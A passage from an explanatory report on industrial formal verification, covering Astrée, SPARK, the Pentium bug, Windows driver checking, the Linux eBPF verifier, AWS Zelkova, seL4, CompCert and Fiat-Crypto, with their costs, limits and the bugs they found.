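Airbus used proof for a narrower purpose, to show that flight-control software has no run-time errors such as overflow. It used Astrée, an abstract interpreter that Patrick Cousot and colleagues developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris. In November 2003, according to its developers, Astrée analyzed the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's primary flight-control program in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus then used it on the A380 before the aircraft's first flight in 2005. Such a proof corresponds to the Silver level described earlier, so it does not show that the program flies the aircraft correctly.

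The analyzer could produce a result without false alarms because of how Airbus writes this code. The program repeatedly reads the sensors, computes, sends commands to the control surfaces and waits for the next clock tick. It contains no recursion (functions that call themselves), so the analyzer can substitute a function's code for each call to it. It never requests new memory while running, so the analyzer can identify every variable in advance. Everything happens inside one endless loop, so most of the work is finding a good invariant for that loop.

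Simple intervals would have produced many false alarms. For example, if a counter may go up by one in each cycle, an interval analysis finds no upper limit and warns of overflow. But if a flight lasts at most ten hours and the program runs 100 cycles per second, the counter cannot exceed 3.6 million, far below the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. Astrée can use such a limit on running time, which then becomes one of the proof's assumptions.

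Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, cause a harder problem. A filter might compute each new value from the two previous ones:

new = 1.5 × last − 0.7 × one before + input

Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, and the analyzer records only that both earlier values lie between −M and M. The new value could then be as large as 2.2M + 1, so the interval grows without limit from cycle to cycle. The actual output stays bounded because consecutive values depend on each other, so Cousot's group extended Astrée to track pairs of consecutive values inside an ellipse. If the ellipse is large enough, every pair inside it leads to another pair inside it, which gives the missing invariant. Flight-control programs reuse the same few kinds of filter, so one such addition could remove many alarms. A web server constantly requests memory and mixes many kinds of data, so it would offer far fewer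 opportunities for such additions.

### SPARK

SPARK builds similar restrictions into a programming language. It also relies heavily on the features of Ada that make proof easier. For example, an Ada programmer can declare a speed as a whole number from 0 to 80. The SPARK tools then generate a verification condition for every calculation that sets a speed, and the proof fails if any calculation could produce a value outside that range.

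As Moy and Aiello explain, a team can apply SPARK to one module at a time and combine it with ordinary Ada, C or C++. This makes SPARK easier to adopt than B, which shapes the whole development, but the guarantee covers only the part written in SPARK. Its best-known users are in aviation and defense. Lockheed Martin used it for the mission computer of the C-130J transport aircraft, and Britain's air traffic service, NATS, used it for iFACTS, which warns controllers of future conflicts between aircraft. The British company Praxis used it for Tokeneer, an entry-control system built for the US National Security Agency to see whether such methods were affordable. Woodcock and colleagues cite Tokeneer as evidence that they can be. NVIDIA has since used SPARK in the firmware of its chips. All these users have to keep the proofs working as the code changes.

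### What regulators and customers ask for

The European standard for railway software, EN 50128 (succeeded by EN 50716 in 2023), "highly recommends" formal methods at its two most demanding safety levels, but it also accepts a process based entirely on testing. European procurement rules prevented RATP from insisting on B, so its tenders asked for B or another method that the bidder could show to have "an equivalent proving capacity". Some suppliers proposed design languages that generate code from diagrams without proving anything about it. RATP responded by giving two suppliers proof tools, and later did proofs itself. In Paris, then, much of the demand for proof came from RATP, and the standard made that demand easier to justify.

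The main aviation standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for checking software that are stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some of these objectives by proof instead of testing. For example, a proof that a function meets its specification can replace its unit tests, which someone would otherwise have to write, review and rerun after changes. Developers still have to test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about source code does not show that the compiled program works on that computer. DO-333 sets conditions for developers who choose proof and leaves others free to rely on tests, so Ter Beek and colleagues overstate its role when they call formal methods a "required part" of developing safety-critical aircraft systems.

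Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of selling formal methods that companies adopt them only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make some task about ten times faster. Checking railway data is one such task.

The software also has to suit formal proof. Like Airbus's flight-control code, the proved parts of Line 14 each run as a single task, repeating every 350 milliseconds without interruption. Engineers can also write down requirements for train control before programming, such as never allowing two trains on the same section of track. And train-control software changes slowly, which spreads the cost of a proof over decades. The method depends on this stability even in its tools. Atelier B's developers froze its main prover in 1998 because improving it would have broken the interactive proofs that users had already saved.

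Where these conditions were weaker, technical success was not enough. CLEARSY and the chip maker STMicroelectronics used an extension of B to derive a circuit design from a proved specification, and the result passed the product's tests. But the approach did not catch on. Engineers had to describe the circuit dozens of times in increasing detail, one model went through 190 revisions, and the work tied up CLEARSY's best specialists.

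## What do chip makers, operating systems and cloud providers check automatically?

Most chip makers use automatic tools to check the circuits they design, though few derive circuits from proved specifications. Operating systems and cloud services also contain verifiers that run without a specialist.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Only about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong, and Intel called the fault "an extremely minor technical problem". After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

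The Pentium used a form of long division in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table and computed

new remainder = 4 × remainder − digit × divisor.

This works only if the remainder never exceeds two thirds of the divisor in size, because the remaining digits can add up to at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + ... = 2/3. If the divisor is 3, the remainder has to stay between −2 and 2. A remainder of 2 is multiplied by 4 to give 8, and choosing the digit 2 then leaves 8 − 6 = 2. But some entries in the Pentium's table gave 0 where they should have given 2. Choosing 0 here leaves a remainder of 8, which is too large for later digits to correct.

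The two-thirds limit is an invariant, and checking it for every table entry would have exposed the bug. Testing was unlikely to expose it because designers who think the chip will never use an entry have no reason to test it.

Intel said a faulty script had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* examined the chip's circuitry, found 16 missing entries, five of which trigger the bug, and traced them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Comparing the finished table with its definition would have caught the script error Intel described, but only a proof that the chip divides correctly would have caught a mistake in the definition itself.

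### Comparing two versions of a circuit

Designers describe a chip in a language that resembles a programming language. Software then translates the description into logic gates and rewrites them many times to make the chip faster or smaller. *Equivalence checking* proves that a rewrite has not changed what the circuit computes. Suppose a tool replaces the first line below with the second, which needs one gate fewer:

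```
out = (a and b) or (a and c)
out = a and (b or c)
```

The checker feeds the same inputs to both versions and uses a solver to search for values of a, b and c that make the outputs differ. There are none, so the versions are equivalent. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, but the two versions usually share much of their internal structure, so the checker can prove matching parts equal one at a time. If the circuit has memory, the checker pairs the memory cells in the two versions and compares only the logic between them.

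Equivalence checking is easy to adopt because the earlier version of a design serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. However, it doesn't catch errors that were already in the original design.

Engineers use model checking to find errors in the original design. They might prove that two units never send data over the same wires at once, or that every request to memory eventually gets an answer. They usually have to check one block of a chip at a time because of state explosion.

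The Pentium bug gave chip makers a strong financial reason to verify their designs, since they cannot repair most circuit errors once a chip is in a customer's computer. Intel's rival AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof that the division routine in its next processor, the K5, was correct. Intel engineers reported in 2009 that mathematical proof had become their main way of checking the Core i7's arithmetic and logic units, replacing much of the usual simulation.

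### Device drivers in Windows

A device driver lets an operating system use a piece of hardware such as a printer or network card. Companies other than Microsoft write most Windows drivers, and many drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research started SLAM, a project to check automatically whether drivers obey the kernel's rules. Microsoft built SLAM into Static Driver Verifier, a tool it released to driver developers in 2006.

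One rule is that a driver must never acquire a lock it already holds, because it would then wait forever for itself, and must never release a lock it does not hold. A standard example from the SLAM project, slightly simplified, is:

```
repeat:
    acquire(lock)
    old = packets
    if request_waiting():
        release(lock)
        packets = packets + 1
until packets == old
release(lock)
```

SLAM translates this into a *Boolean program*, in which every variable is either true or false. The first version records only whether the driver holds the lock. In that version, a run can skip the "if" block, go round the loop again and acquire the lock twice. SLAM compares this run with the original code and finds it impossible: without a waiting request, packets still equals old, so the loop ends. It therefore adds a second variable, same, which is true when packets equals old:

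```
repeat:
    assert not locked;  locked = true
    same = true
    if either_way():
        assert locked;  locked = false
        same = false
until same
assert locked;  locked = false
```

Two variables give only four possible states at each line, so a model checker can check them all. The variable locked is false whenever the loop repeats and true whenever it ends, so the driver obeys the rule. This method, the counterexample-guided refinement described earlier, can still run out of time on harder drivers.

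In 2010 SLAM's developers reported that a new version had reduced false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for one common class of drivers. Microsoft made the tool a required check for Windows 7 drivers. Driver developers did not have to write specifications, because Microsoft supplied the rules and a model of how Windows calls a driver. The rules cover only how a driver interacts with Windows, so a driver that obeys them all may still have other faults, such as printing the wrong page.

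Microsoft removed Static Driver Verifier from its driver kit in 2024. It now recommends CodeQL, which searches code for patterns that often indicate errors but does not prove that errors are absent.

### Programs that Linux checks before running

Linux verifies eBPF programs on the user's own machine, just before they run. These are small programs that users can load into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024) note in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* that developers increasingly use eBPF to program entire kernel components.

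An unsafe eBPF program could corrupt memory, leak secrets or freeze the computer, so a verifier inside the kernel examines each program once, before it runs, and either admits or rejects it. Checking each memory access as the program runs instead would slow it down.

The verifier is an abstract interpreter that tracks the range of values each variable can have. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives the example of a value between 10 and 30. When the program tests whether the value is greater than 20, the verifier follows one branch with the range 21 to 30 and the other with 10 to 20. Similarly, if a program checks that a network packet has at least 14 bytes, the verifier lets it read bytes 0 to 13 on the branch where the check succeeded, but rejects the program if it tries to read byte 14.

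To make sure that this analysis always finishes, the verifier enforces strict rules:

- every loop must end after a limited number of rounds, and until Linux 5.3 loops were not allowed at all;
- a program may not read memory it has not been given access to, or a variable that has no value yet;
- it may not contain instructions that can never run;
- the verifier must finish after inspecting at most a million instructions, counting repeats.

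A loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times uses at least 2,000 of the verifier's million-instruction limit. The verifier saves some work by *pruning*. As the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* explains, the verifier can skip the rest of a path if it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state already covers. If a program still exceeds the limit, the verifier rejects it. The verifier doesn't have to solve the halting problem because it may reject a program that would have stopped. Developers often avoid the limit by splitting a large program into several that call one another, since the verifier counts each separately.

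Some safe programs fail these checks. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte area of memory. If the first takes up u bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − u, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting position and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and does not record that the two never add up to more than 800. It therefore calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

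Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from public bug reports, programmers' questions and the kernel's own tests. The program contained a mistake in 191 cases, but the source code was correct in the other 44 (19%). The compiler caused 18 of those 44 rejections by rearranging the code so that the verifier could no longer track a fact it needed. The system's setup caused 14, and the verifier's limitations caused 12. The share of rejections with correct source code may be quite different in everyday use, since people tend to report the cases that puzzle them.

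A research extension called BCF tries to get such programs accepted. When the verifier cannot prove that an operation is safe, an SMT solver outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a small proof checker inside the kernel checks it. For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. BCF has let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it used to reject. But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. Some proof steps went unchecked, and an attacker could forge a proof that an unsafe program was safe. They verified a replacement, Keel, in Lean, and it is also 1.3 times as fast.

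### Errors in the eBPF verifier

The standard eBPF verifier has bugs of its own, some of them serious. In 2021, security researchers disclosed that it miscalculated the range of a 32-bit value after certain operations on its bits. Attackers can exploit this kind of error with simple arithmetic. For example, the verifier might calculate that a variable is always 0 when it is actually 1 as the program runs. If the program multiplies that variable by a million and adds the result to a memory address, the verifier allows the access because it calculates that the address won't change, but the program reaches memory a million bytes away. An attacker may be able to use that access to take over the machine. Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

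*BeePL* (2025) points out that nobody had written a formal specification of what makes an eBPF program safe, which is part of why it is hard to prove the verifier correct. Researchers have proved parts of the verifier correct. Besides ranges, the verifier tracks whether each bit of a number is 0, 1 or unknown. If all the bits of an 8-bit number are unknown and the program multiplies it by 14, the verifier can still conclude that the last bit of the result is 0, because 14 is even. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new routine for this kind of multiplication. The routine became part of Linux 6.18.

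However, much of the verifier remains unproved. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* reported more than 100 further bugs, which AI models found by attempting informal correctness proofs. Maintainers have patched the one bug that Anthropic described, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

### Who can read this file?

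Amazon's cloud customers control access to their data by writing policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. A request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate this with the files of a university course:

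```
allow  anyone    to read  cs240/*
deny   students  to read  cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The asterisk stands for any text, so the first rule covers every file in the course's folder. Let p be the person who makes a request and r the file. The policy allows p to read r exactly when

r starts with "cs240/" and not (p = students and r = "cs240/Answer.pdf").

To find out whether an outsider can read anything, we add the condition that p is neither a student nor a teaching assistant and run the solver. It might return p = "stranger" and r = "cs240/Answer.pdf". The second rule applies only to students, so anyone else in the world can read the answers.

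A safer policy names the people it admits:

```
allow  students    to read  cs240/Exam.pdf
allow  assistants  to read  cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf
```

Now a rule can allow the request only if p is a student or an assistant. Adding the condition that p is an outsider leaves the formula with no solution, which proves that the policy lets no outsider read any file. A tool that only searched for suspicious asterisks could not prove this, because it ignores how rules and conditions interact.

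In theory, wildcards such as the asterisk can make these questions extremely hard to solve. But the policy language has no loops, and Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova could answer 99% of real questions in under 160 milliseconds. Within five years, Zelkova went from handling about a thousand solver queries a day to more than a billion, though one policy can generate many queries. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* gives a similar total for all of Amazon's solver use, so Zelkova presumably accounts for most of it.

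At this scale, a slow answer can make customers lose access to their own files, even if they have changed nothing. Amazon's storage service uses Zelkova to block public access, and if the solvers run out of time, it treats the data as public and restricts access. When Amazon's engineers tested a newer version of one solver, it solved some queries that the old version could not, but timed out on others that the old one had solved, so they ran both and used whichever answer came first.

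Most customers also don't want to write specifications, so Amazon built IAM Access Analyzer, which uses Zelkova to list who outside a customer's account or organization can reach the customer's data. The customer only has to decide whether each entry is intended. This is much easier than stating in advance everything a policy should forbid, but someone still has to read the list carefully.

The guarantee also has gaps. About a year after Amazon introduced some of these features, Dark Reading pointed out that Amazon's definition of "public" came with many caveats and that the tools covered only a few major services. The tools could also miss a leak in which a service used one set of permissions to read confidential data and another to copy it somewhere public.

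### Models of designs

Amazon's engineers designed a newer policy language, Cedar, together with its proofs. Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies easier for tools to analyze. The engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. Customers use a separate program written in Rust, so the engineers run both it and the model on millions of random inputs to check that the results match.

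In 2024 Cedar's developers reported that writing the proofs had revealed four bugs in the part that checks policies for errors, and that random testing had found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The proofs cover a model of Cedar, and the developers use testing to check that the Rust program matches it.

Amazon also uses TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for describing system designs. It is especially useful for systems that run on many computers, where messages can arrive late or twice and any machine can fail at any time. Engineers describe the possible steps, and a model checker explores the orders in which they can occur. In the design of the database DynamoDB, the checker found a bug that reviews and extensive testing had missed, which could lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps.

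The model checker usually covers only a few machines, and engineers still have to turn the design into code correctly. Someone also has to write the model, so TLA+ is less automatic than Zelkova. Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* says that coding agents have made it easier to use, though people still have to review the specifications.

### Finding bugs without proving their absence

Infer, a tool that Meta uses to check its apps, doesn't guarantee that it will find every bug, which allows it to run faster and give fewer irrelevant warnings. It grew out of research on proving that programs use memory correctly. It analyzes each function separately and saves a summary, so when a programmer changes one function, it can reuse the summaries of most others and report likely bugs within minutes.

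The timing of the reports mattered a great deal. At first, Meta ran Infer overnight and gave programmers lists of possible errors, almost none of which they fixed. When Meta showed programmers the same kind of report while colleagues were reviewing their changes, they fixed more than 70%. By 2019, they had fixed over 100,000 of the problems Infer reported.

### What makes unattended checking possible

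Most of these tools accept a restricted kind of input and ask the same question every time. Specialists choose the question once, and the tool can then apply it to millions of programs or policies. Each tool also needs a way to respond when it cannot reach an answer:

| Tool | Question | If it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checker | Do two circuits give the same outputs? | Engineers investigate |
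| Static Driver Verifier | Does the driver obey Microsoft's rules? | It reports no result |
| eBPF verifier | Is the program safe to load? | The kernel rejects it |
| Zelkova, in Amazon's storage service | Does the policy allow public access? | The service restricts access |
| Infer | Does this change contain a likely bug? | It may report nothing |

The eBPF verifier comes closest to the check a self-modifying AI system would need, because it accepts or rejects new code before it runs, without relying on trust in the code's author. But it works only on small programs and checks only a limited set of safety properties.

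## What did it take to verify an operating-system kernel and a compiler?

In the 2000s, two research groups tried to prove that a complete operating-system kernel and a complete compiler do exactly what their specifications require. The Australian research center NICTA developed the kernel, seL4, and Inria in France developed the compiler, CompCert. People wrote most of both proofs by hand, and the effort has since shaped expectations of how much work full verification takes.

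### A kernel small enough to verify

A *microkernel* is a kernel that keeps the code with full control of the hardware as small as possible. It controls access to memory, passes messages between programs and divides up processor time. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs, isolated from one another. When the group finished its first proof in July 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

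*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that the group designed the kernel to make the proof easier. The kernel runs on one processor core and checks for interrupts only at chosen points, so the proof rarely has to consider what else might happen halfway through an operation. Most requests to the kernel have two phases. The first checks that the request is allowed, without changing anything, and the second carries it out and cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. This design slows the response to interrupts. seL4 could take up to 481 microseconds to respond, about ten times as long as the group thought achievable without the proof.

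The proof works by refinement, like the B method, but in the proof assistant Isabelle. It connects four descriptions of the kernel:

- The *abstract specification* describes what each request does. In its original form, for instance, it let the scheduler pick any program that was ready to run.
- The *executable specification* adds data structures and algorithms, such as lists of waiting programs in order of priority. A tool generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
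- The C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed, stores those lists using pointers.
- The binary is what the processor runs.

Most of the work went into invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. One invariant might be that every backward link in a list points to the right element. The group had to prove that every kernel operation preserves it, even operations unrelated to the list, because a stray write through a pointer could damage the list from anywhere.

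A later project extended the proof to the binary. According to the microkerneldude blog, the project's tools convert the C code and the binary into a common language, and SMT solvers then prove them equivalent one short section at a time, much as equivalence checkers compare two circuits. Users therefore don't have to trust the C compiler on processors that the tools support.

### What the proof cost and what it found

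| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Later: security proofs | 4.1 |
| Later: proof from C to binary | 2 |

The proof that the C code meets its specification took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for the kernel itself. The design and proof together took a little over four calendar years, not the "twenty years" that some press reports give. Klein and colleagues expected that verifying another kernel of this kind with the same methods would take only six person-years, because the tools already existed.

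Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and work on another processor had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code. The proof uncovered 144 more. Many were simple slips. In one place, the code compared the "no interrupt" signal with zero, but the hardware sends 255. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of proof, because the group had not tested the kernel as thoroughly as a company would test a finished product. The earlier proof step had already exposed design errors, such as missing checks on users' input.

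Some changes to the kernel took far more work to verify than others. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. But when the group added single-use permissions for replying to messages, a change to less than 5% of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year. The new permissions appeared and disappeared in the middle of other operations, which broke assumptions throughout the proof.

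### Security and its assumptions

A kernel can meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something harmful. The group therefore also proved the security properties of *integrity* (a program cannot change data without permission) and *confidentiality* (a program cannot learn information without permission).

Integrity took only 7.4 person-months to prove because the group could work with the abstract specification and use refinement to carry the result over to the C code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, partly because refinement does not always preserve it. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready, an implementation that bases its choice on a secret still meets the specification, but other programs could work out the secret from the order in which they run. The group had to remove such free choices from the specification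 and update the existing proofs, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months.

These proofs originally covered 32-bit Arm processors. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

The project publishes its remaining assumptions. The main ones in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

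- the hardware works as the formal model predicts;
- the assembly code is correct, including the code that manages the processor's caches;
- about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a correct initial state;
- no device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly;
- for confidentiality, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The last assumption is known to be false, because a program may learn a secret by measuring how long operations take. The confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels.

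In July 2026 the cache assumption also turned out to be false in some configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel crashed if a program with enough authority over memory requested a cache operation on a page no longer in use. Every earlier version had the bug, including verified configurations. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers then audited the code outside the proofs and, in the next release, fixed further problems, some of which Anthropic had reported.

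### Cars, drones and a helicopter

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used the seL4 kernel in production cars since 2024, and seL4 also runs in national security systems and autonomous aircraft (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, admits that it is hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most successful deployments involved its creators or companies that had hired several graduates of the creators' university.

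The best-known trial of seL4 was part of HACMS, a program that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. When the program began, hired attackers could easily take over the helicopter. Engineers then divided its software into isolated parts running on seL4 and put the camera's Linux software in its own virtual machine.

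In 2015 the attackers got six weeks with the new system. They started with control of the camera's virtual machine, far more access than a real attacker would normally have, and had to reach the flight controls from there. They failed to break out of the virtual machine or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

Proof was only one of the changes, so the trial does not show how much it contributed. An unverified microkernel with the same division into parts might also have withstood the attacks for six weeks. But the result shows that engineers could protect an existing aircraft even though much of its software remained unverified. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA invited participants to take over a drone running seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

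### What a correct compiler guarantees

A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler translates the code wrongly. The seL4 project addressed this by checking the compiler's translation of one program, the kernel. The CompCert compiler comes with a proof that it correctly translates every C program it accepts.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's *behavior* as everything an outside observer can see: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array. If S is the source program and C is the compiled one, the guarantee is:

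If S cannot go wrong, then every possible behavior of C is also a possible behavior of S.

The compiled program need not have every behavior that the source program allows. In C, the compiler may choose which function to call first in an expression such as f() + g(). If both functions print something, the source program has two possible behaviors, and the compiled program needs to have only one of them. Because the guarantee requires that S cannot go wrong, it does not apply to a program that reads outside an array. It also does not cover running time, which is not part of a program's behavior in this sense.

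CompCert translates a program in 14 steps, and Leroy's group proved each step separately. One step decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, its fastest storage:

```
a = read()
b = a + 1
c = b * 2
return a + c
```

The program no longer needs b after the third line, so c can reuse b's register. But a needs its own register until the end. Good methods for choosing registers are difficult to prove correct, so CompCert uses an unverified routine to choose them. A small verified checker then checks that variables needed at the same time never share a register. If the routine makes a mistake, CompCert stops with an error instead of producing a wrong program.

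The correctness proof for this step uses the invariant that each variable's register holds the right value *as long as the program still needs that variable*. Without the last condition, the invariant would fail on the third line, where c overwrites b.

The first version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. About 14% of the lines were the compiler, 10% defined the languages involved, and 76% were proof. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* puts the totals at about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018. In Leroy's small set of tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second optimization level.

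The German company AbsInt sells commercial licenses for CompCert. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen has used it to compile control software for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

### Attacking compilers with random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes how they compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. The main difficulty was generating programs with only one correct result, because the C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behavior, cases in which a compiler may do anything.

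They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced a wrong program without warning.

CompCert was no exception, but the wrong translations they found came from outside its proof. Six bugs were in the unverified first stage, which reads the C code and simplifies it. One of them affected this function:

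```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression 1 && x is always 0 or 1, so the function should always return 1 (true). CompCert's version returned 0, presumably because it treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores a number in 16 bits, but the model set no limit on the number's size, so CompCert could generate one that did not fit. The assembler, which turns CompCert's output into binary code, rejected these instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

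Leroy's group responded to the first set of bugs by verifying more of the first stage. The Utah group then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations. In every other compiler they tested, they had found bugs in the middle stages, which do most of the optimization. CompCert has fewer optimizations to get wrong, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

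In later tests, the gap between CompCert and the unverified compilers was smaller. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and found no bugs in it, though one program exposed a bug in GCC. Another million, with CompCert 2.1, exposed no bugs in CompCert, GCC or LLVM's C compiler. By then, developers had fixed most of the bugs that Csmith had found in GCC and LLVM. Still, a million programs are a tiny sample, and Csmith's early versions did not generate floating-point calculations or recursion.

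### What would a million lines cost?

| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | about 5,900 lines of Rocq |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 32,000 lines |
| Lines of proof per line of program | 23 | 5.4 |
| Person-years | 20.5, of which 11 specific to seL4 | 3, including writing the compiler |

The ratio for seL4 rises to 27 if we count only the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covered, a figure from Trustworthy Systems, the group that created the kernel. CompCert's ratio is lower partly because its developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language, so they could reason about it directly. They also avoided pointers and data that change in place, which cause much of the difficulty of verifying a kernel.

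At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a program of a million lines would need 23 million lines of proof. If effort grew in the same proportion, the 11 person-years specific to seL4 would become nearly 1,300.

Even 1,300 person-years may be far too optimistic, because Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A million lines is 115 times the size of seL4, so if the specification grew in proportion, the effort would be about 13,000 times as large, or 145,000 person-years. The lower estimate would be right only if engineers could divide the program into 115 parts and verify each without considering the others. The effort needed to verify a large program therefore depends heavily on how well its designers have separated its parts.

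The cost of verification can be reasonable for a small, critical program. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 and its proof at $362 per line, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Most commercial software is developed without the expense of such certification. The seL4 figure is also based on proofs written by people, and AI agents have begun to do some of that work.

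## Why have cryptography and smart contracts adopted verification?

Cryptographic routines and smart contracts are mostly small programs that attackers study closely, and one mistake can be very expensive. A proof is therefore easier to justify for them than for most software.

In cryptography, a standards body has usually already written the specification. It defines each algorithm mathematically, and these definitions, like train-control software, rarely change. The routines also depend on very little other code, as *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* points out. But a cloud service runs at least one cryptographic routine for every packet of data, so programmers optimize the routines for speed until they barely resemble the standard, which makes them harder to verify.

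### Fast arithmetic with a proof

Most secure web connections use elliptic-curve cryptography, which multiplies numbers of about 256 bits and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Processors usually multiply only 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into parts, called *limbs*. They also look for ways to avoid division, which is slow.

One shortcut is easiest to see in decimal. Dividing 100 by 99 leaves a remainder of 1, so to find the remainder when 4,567 is divided by 99, we can add 45 and 67 to get 112, then add 1 and 12 to get 13.

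*Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2020) describes Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates code that uses this shortcut and proves it correct. Handwritten versions had a poor record. The paper quotes a message about OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, in which the writer admits that several "doesn't overflow" comments were wrong, and the first fix was wrong too.

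Their worked example uses the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which is smaller than the primes browsers use. Dividing 2¹²⁷ by this prime leaves remainder 1. Each number has three limbs, of 43, 42 and 42 bits:

s = s0 + 2⁴³ × s1 + 2⁸⁵ × s2

To multiply s by t, the program multiplies every limb of s by every limb of t. The product of s1 and t2 has to be multiplied by 2⁴³ × 2⁸⁵ = 2¹²⁸, which is 2 × 2¹²⁷, so the program can multiply it by 2 instead. Treating the other products in the same way gives three limbs again:

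```
r0 = s0*t0 + 2*s1*t2 + 2*s2*t1
r1 = s0*t1 + s1*t0 + s2*t2
r2 = s0*t2 + 2*s1*t1 + s2*t0
```

The theorem is that r0 + 2⁴³ × r1 + 2⁸⁵ × r2 leaves the same remainder as s × t when divided by 2¹²⁷ − 1. The unusual limb sizes add up to exactly 127 bits, so the program never has to divide.

Experts used to work out such formulas by hand for each prime and type of processor. Erbsen's group wrote general templates in Rocq and proved them correct for all suitable primes and limb sizes. For each prime, Fiat-Crypto fills in the template and uses abstract interpretation with intervals to bound the size of each result. In the example, r0 stays below 2⁸⁷, so it needs more than one 64-bit word. The trusted base includes Rocq's proof checker, the C compiler, and a simple program that prints the generated code as C.

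In one test on Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve, the generated code took about 10% less processor time than the best-known handwritten C but 25% more than the fastest handwritten assembly. Google adopted the code in BoringSSL, the cryptographic library in Chrome and Android. In 2020 Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all secure connections from browsers used it. *Fiat Cryptography*, an undated slide deck from the project, puts the share at "probably over 95%".

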